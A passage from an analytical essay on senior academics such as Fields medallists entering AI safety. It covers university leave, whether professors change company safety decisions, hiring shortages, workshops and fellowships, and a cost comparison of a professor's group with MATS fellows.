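Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, is both a Harvard professor and a safety researcher at OpenAI. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives him both titles and reports that he publicly welcomed Tsimerman to the company. He taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in the autumn of 2025. His students could learn from a professor who knows, as few do, how a company makes its models safer.

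A professor who also works for a company can't tell students everything he knows, and when he comments on AI policy, listeners have to decide how much the company influences his opinion. Such joint posts are not new outside AI safety. Sanja Fidler, a University of Toronto professor, was also Nvidia's vice president of AI research until she left the company in August 2026, as Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T prof Sanja Fidler leaves as Nvidia’s VP of AI*.

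### What leave does to a department

Rules vary, but a professor who wants to join a company usually asks her university for a year of unpaid leave. She can often extend the leave for a second year, after which many universities expect her to come back or resign.

The department may save money. If it stops paying a $250,000 salary and hires temporary lecturers to teach four courses at $15,000 each, it saves $190,000. But temporary lecturers don't usually supervise doctoral students. Suppose a department has 12 AI professors with five students each. If three professors go on leave and the other nine take over their students, each of the nine will have six or seven. Some students will instead keep an adviser who is 2,000 miles away and can't discuss her current work because it is confidential.

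Tsimerman's absence probably affects fewer students than most professors' would. He had stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, Cohen reports, and had already spent the previous academic year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The university also loses some prestige, since he is the first scholar based at a Canadian institution to win the Fields Medal, according to the University of Toronto's *Nobel Prize of mathematics*.

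In his absence, another Toronto mathematics professor, Yevgeny Liokumovich, is teaching a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety in the autumn of 2026. The course is one of the Fields Institute's Fields Academy Shared Graduate Courses. It takes up to 60 students and is free to those from the institute's partner universities. A student who wants to enter the field may gain more from such a course than from a famous adviser who is away.

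### Whether senior academics change companies' decisions

The public evidence is thin. In Aaronson's case, the company had a working safety tool, the watermark, but decided against using it, partly for commercial reasons. Barak's case offers some evidence on the other side. He helped develop deliberative alignment at OpenAI, which trains a model to reason about the company's written safety rules before it answers, and OpenAI has used the method in its products. But he was one of many authors, and the company might have done the same without him. The method also made the product better at handling requests, so managers had less reason to resist it than to resist the watermark. Tsimerman's move is too recent to judge.

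These cases could give too negative an impression, because quarrels and resignations get into the newspapers, while a professor who persuaded a company to delay a model by two months might not tell anyone, and neither might the company. They could also give too positive an impression, because hiring a Fields medallist gives a company a reputation for taking safety seriously whether or not anyone there listens to him.

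Outsiders could check some of this. Companies publish safety documents with their major models, so anyone can search them for methods that a particular professor proposed. Outsiders could also count how many of her papers report embarrassing results about her employer's models, and compare that with the number about other companies' models. Universities could announce when a leave ends. Tsimerman's institute could disclose whether its director has a salary or shares from OpenAI, and whether his contract limits what he may say about the company.

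The most useful record would list the objections safety staff raised before each release and what managers did about them. A company could let an independent reviewer such as METR see the full list and publish only the totals. This would work only if employees felt free to talk to the reviewer, and those at OpenAI may feel less free since October. A simpler check will be possible in January 2027, when the institute's first full semester begins. The institute's visitors could say whether any company has let them study a model the public can't use.

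## How senior entrants differ from junior recruits

A funder with a limited budget may have to choose between helping professors move into AI safety and training people at the start of their careers. Training costs much less per person, and there are plenty of applicants. The better choice depends largely on what AI safety organizations are short of.

### What organizations say they lack

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the field's hiring needs. The main finding was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Money alone doesn't solve this, because a senior researcher can supervise only so many people well. Organizations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision, and turn away juniors who might have become supervisors in a few years.

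*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, also concludes that technical research is short of supervisors. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. At five juniors per supervisor, they would need 400 to 500 supervisors, but the dedicated technical organizations had only about 620 staff of all ranks in 2025. Companies and universities will supervise some of these people and others will leave the field, but the shortage still looks large.

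Other kinds of staff are scarce too. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that leaders had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Research supervisors aren't on that list, and Barnes concludes that people don't need ten years' experience to contribute. The two surveys probably differ because MATS concentrated on technical research. The 2026 review also found a shortage of senior operations staff and only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide. So experienced supervisors may well be the scarcest group in technical research, but there isn't good evidence that they are the scarcest in AI safety as a whole.

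A professor who has just moved into AI safety may not yet have the "research taste" that employers want, meaning the ability to pick promising directions in the field and judge the right size for a project. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and rely much more on assessments from safety researchers they know. Jobs that put safety methods into a company's products usually require years of industrial software experience, which few professors have.

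Managing research looks like a better fit for senior academics. According to the 2026 review, research managers are particularly hard to find and needn't be great researchers themselves. Someone who has run a university research group for twenty years has already done much of this job.

### The two groups compared

| | Senior entrant | Junior recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to become productive | About two years for Russell and Bengio to produce new agendas | Often some months after a fellowship for a first paper |
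| People supervised | Often four to eight from the start | None at first |
| Cost | Several hundred thousand dollars a year for a small group | About $41,000 for a fellowship, then a salary |
| Credibility with governments | Can get a hearing on reputation | Usually needs government experience or a senior ally |
| Credibility with journals | Strong record, but in another subject | Little record, though coauthors can help |
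| Earlier methods | Many, with reasons to keep using them | Few, but mentors pass on theirs |
| Likelihood of staying | Uncertain, and returning to the old subject is easy | About 80% for MATS alumni |

The times in the table aren't strictly comparable, because starting a research agenda is harder than writing a first paper. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 36% of the 33 respondents from the eighth round had published something since the program, compared with 73% of the 30 from the seventh. Alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true figures are probably lower. A professor who joins an existing line of work with a specialist coauthor could publish as quickly as a fellow, though the pivot penalty suggests her first safety papers will have less impact than her old ones.

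A professor can also supervise others, while a training program has to find supervisors for its recruits. MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors in its winter 2023–24 round, and it now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. A program that large has to persuade many experienced people to help, though each fellow doesn't necessarily need almost all of one mentor's time, since several mentors may share a fellow.

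A professor's title may get her invited to testify, but she may still need to learn how a legislature works. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Reputation matters even less at the leading machine learning conferences, where reviewers normally don't see the authors' names. Inexperience evidently doesn't keep people from publishing, since MATS fellows have coauthored more than 150 papers, according to the program's summer 2026 announcement.

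Junior recruits, like professors, can become attached to old methods. MATS fellows apply to particular mentors, so a junior with no favorite method may soon adopt the mentor's. Wentworth prefers people who know a physicist's range of techniques to people who know few.

Ryan Kidd of MATS reports that 80% of the program's pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. According to the 2026 review, fellowships in general probably do no better, and short or remote ones may do worse. There is no equally simple figure for how many professors stay in the field. The studies of targeted grants suggest that many researchers drift back toward their earlier topics once the money ends, and a tenured professor can leave AI safety without changing jobs.

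### Workshops, calls and fellowships

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs the best-known workshops for established researchers. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) says the workshops mainly target machine learning researchers, because reducing AI risks will take more contributors as well as more productive ones. The December 2023 workshop in New Orleans drew 149 people, and the one in San Diego two years later drew over 300, a record at the time, according to Gleave's *AI in 2025* (2025). Others followed in London and Seoul in 2026.

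We can't tell from workshop attendance how many people changed their research. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) describes the talks and the positive feedback but doesn't count changes of direction. Many attendees came from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations that already worked on alignment. FAR.AI's *Events* page quotes Brad Knox, a research professor at the University of Texas at Austin, who called the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he had attended. His comment is good evidence that he found it useful, but he may already have been working on alignment.

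There are better figures for one-to-one conversations. In the follow-up to the 2022 interviews with AI researchers, 51% told Gates that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though far fewer had done anything new at work. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held similar calls with mid-career machine learning researchers and engineers, including professors. Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 2.3% of those it contacted responded. About half of the people who had a call gave feedback straight afterward, and 78% of these said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

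Most of the reported effects were small. In an earlier breakdown of 86 responses from 161 calls, 62% of respondents expected to move faster by up to three months, and only three people reported a significant change of trajectory. In 2025 Arkose sought at least $200,000, on top of its remaining reserves, for another 300 to 800 calls. If 3 in every 161 calls changed someone's trajectory, the new money would have paid for between 6 and 15 such changes, at roughly $13,000 to $36,000 each. That would compare well with the cost of a fellowship if what people report at the end of a 37-minute call predicts what they do in their careers. Arkose also followed up six months later to ask what people had done, but it shared few individual results for privacy reasons. It closed for lack of funding, and the funders who turned it down gave little or no explanation.

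MATS has more visible results. Kidd says that 10% of its earlier alumni founded AI safety organizations or teams, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. In an older survey, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. But MATS had about 2,200 applicants for some 120 offers in summer 2026. People who pass that selection might have done well in AI safety anyway, so the success of alumni may overstate the training's effect.

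### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for a similar effect in biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm collected other papers on the same subjects as each scientist's recent papers, regardless of author. One such subfield, on how yeast forms spores, started with 72 related papers. The researchers then compared 3,076 of these subfields with similar ones around eminent scientists who were still alive.

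After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the overall change should be roughly

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues measured directly, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that the subfields grew. The mix of people working in them changed more clearly, since the additional papers came largely from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions, drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

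The stars seem to have kept outsiders away without trying to. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on government panels that judge grant proposals, and another three had edited journals. But the influx was largest where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished, which suggests that outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge someone so eminent. It looked smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or received much of the subfield's money, though those differences were not always statistically significant.

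An eminent scientist can hold back a field she already dominates. A number theorist who enters AI safety has more in common with the outsiders Azoulay and colleagues studied, who entered a subfield after one of its eminent scientists died. Those outsiders were new to the subfield but not necessarily to science. This evidence suggests that experienced people from elsewhere can do a subject a lot of good, and it counts against the idea that they are too set in their ways. So does older research cited in the same study, which found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

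A senior entrant who succeeds could later discourage work on other approaches. If a Fields medallist's approach to alignment attracted most of the mathematicians and most of the money, a doctoral student with a different idea might choose another subject, even if the medallist would have welcomed the idea. Funders could reduce this risk by supporting some people who have no connection to the medallist's group.

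The comparison with AI safety is loose. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics. They also expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs expensive equipment, as work on the largest AI models does. The outsiders' total output didn't rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A professor who redirects her group likewise takes some research away from her old subject.

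### One professor or 33 fellows

Suppose a professor with a group of eight moves four doctoral students and half of her own time to AI safety for three years. At the costs assumed earlier for Aaronson's group, with overhead of 15%, a funder would pay

Annual cost = 1.15 × (4 × $75,000 + $50,000 + $40,000) = $448,500

That is about $1.35 million over three years. Kidd estimates that an additional MATS fellow costs $40,800, so the same money would pay for 33 fellows.

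To compare them, count the years of AI safety research that each choice adds over those three years. The professor's group adds (4 + 0.5) × 3 = 13.5 years, assuming that none of them would have worked on safety without the grant. The fellows add 7.6 years during a 12-week program. After that, a fellow adds 2.77 more years only by filling a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. If *J* fellows do so,

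Years added by the fellows = 7.6 + 2.77 × *J*

| Fellows who fill an otherwise empty job | Years added by the fellows | Years added by the professor's group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 35.3 | 13.5 |
| 26 | 79.6 | 13.5 |

The last row applies MATS's 80% to the 33 fellows and assumes that none of them takes a job from someone else. The fellows' total exceeds that of the professor's group once *J* reaches three. Other assumptions matter much less. If the professor's own time were worth five times a fellow's, her group's total would rise to 19.5, and the fellows would need a *J* of five to exceed it. If her students spent half of their first year learning the subject, her group's total would fall to 11.5.

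The result therefore depends mostly on *J*, and a shortage of supervisors keeps *J* low. If an organization has money for ten juniors but can supervise only four, an extra fellow who gets one of the four jobs probably displaces another applicant. The professor doesn't face this problem because her students already have a supervisor. But founders create jobs. If 10% of the 33 fellows, or about three people, started an organization or team that they wouldn't have started without the program, that would be enough to change the result of the comparison.

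How much the professor's grant adds also depends on what she would have done without it. If there was an even chance that she would have moved her group anyway, the grant adds only 6.75 years on average, less than the fellows add even if *J* is zero. Some fellows would also have worked on alignment anyway. In the winter 2023–24 round, 24% said they might otherwise have spent the time on independent alignment research.

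The two choices cost the same only for the first funder. If 26 fellows went on to jobs at $150,000 a year, their employers would spend nearly $11 million on them before the three years ended. The professor may also be able to save safety funders money by seeking grants elsewhere. In a comment on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one reader suggested that academics apply to traditional funders first, leaving more safety funding for independent researchers, who have fewer places to apply.

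### Experience when AI does much of the work

By late 2025, MATS's interviewees had already seen AI change the value of experience. Some teams at the leading companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as they increasingly gave whole software features to AI agents. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than junior ones because they noticed badly designed code and could explain what was wrong with it. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later.

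The organizations MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff to carry out technical work. Most of the technical organizations also expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. AI systems have taken over much more research since those interviews, so both changes may come sooner. MATS's previous round consisted of 31 interviews, reported by yams, Jones and colleagues in 2024. MATS hasn't formally checked how well the forecasts from that round held up, so the newer ones deserve some caution.

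AI could also make the shortage of supervisors worse. Suppose students' results can't be relied on until they're checked, and a supervisor can properly check 20 a week. If each student produces two a week, she can supervise ten students. If AI agents let each student produce ten, she can supervise only two, unless she trusts an AI to do some of the checking.

AI raises the value of experience in machine learning and safety research more clearly than it raises the value of seniority in general. A mathematician's skill at long proofs has lost value, though her ability to notice that a question is badly posed should keep its value for longer. Someone who has trained neural networks for ten years will probably be better than a mathematician new to AI safety at noticing that a surprising result comes from a bug. If AI systems also become better than people at choosing problems, even the advantage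 of experience in machine learning and safety research may not last long.

An organization that gives its junior work to AI saves money now, but in ten years it will have fewer experienced people to promote to supervisor. Universities have more reason to keep training beginners, because teaching is part of their purpose. A professor who moves into AI safety could keep training them after other employers have stopped, if she can still fund students.
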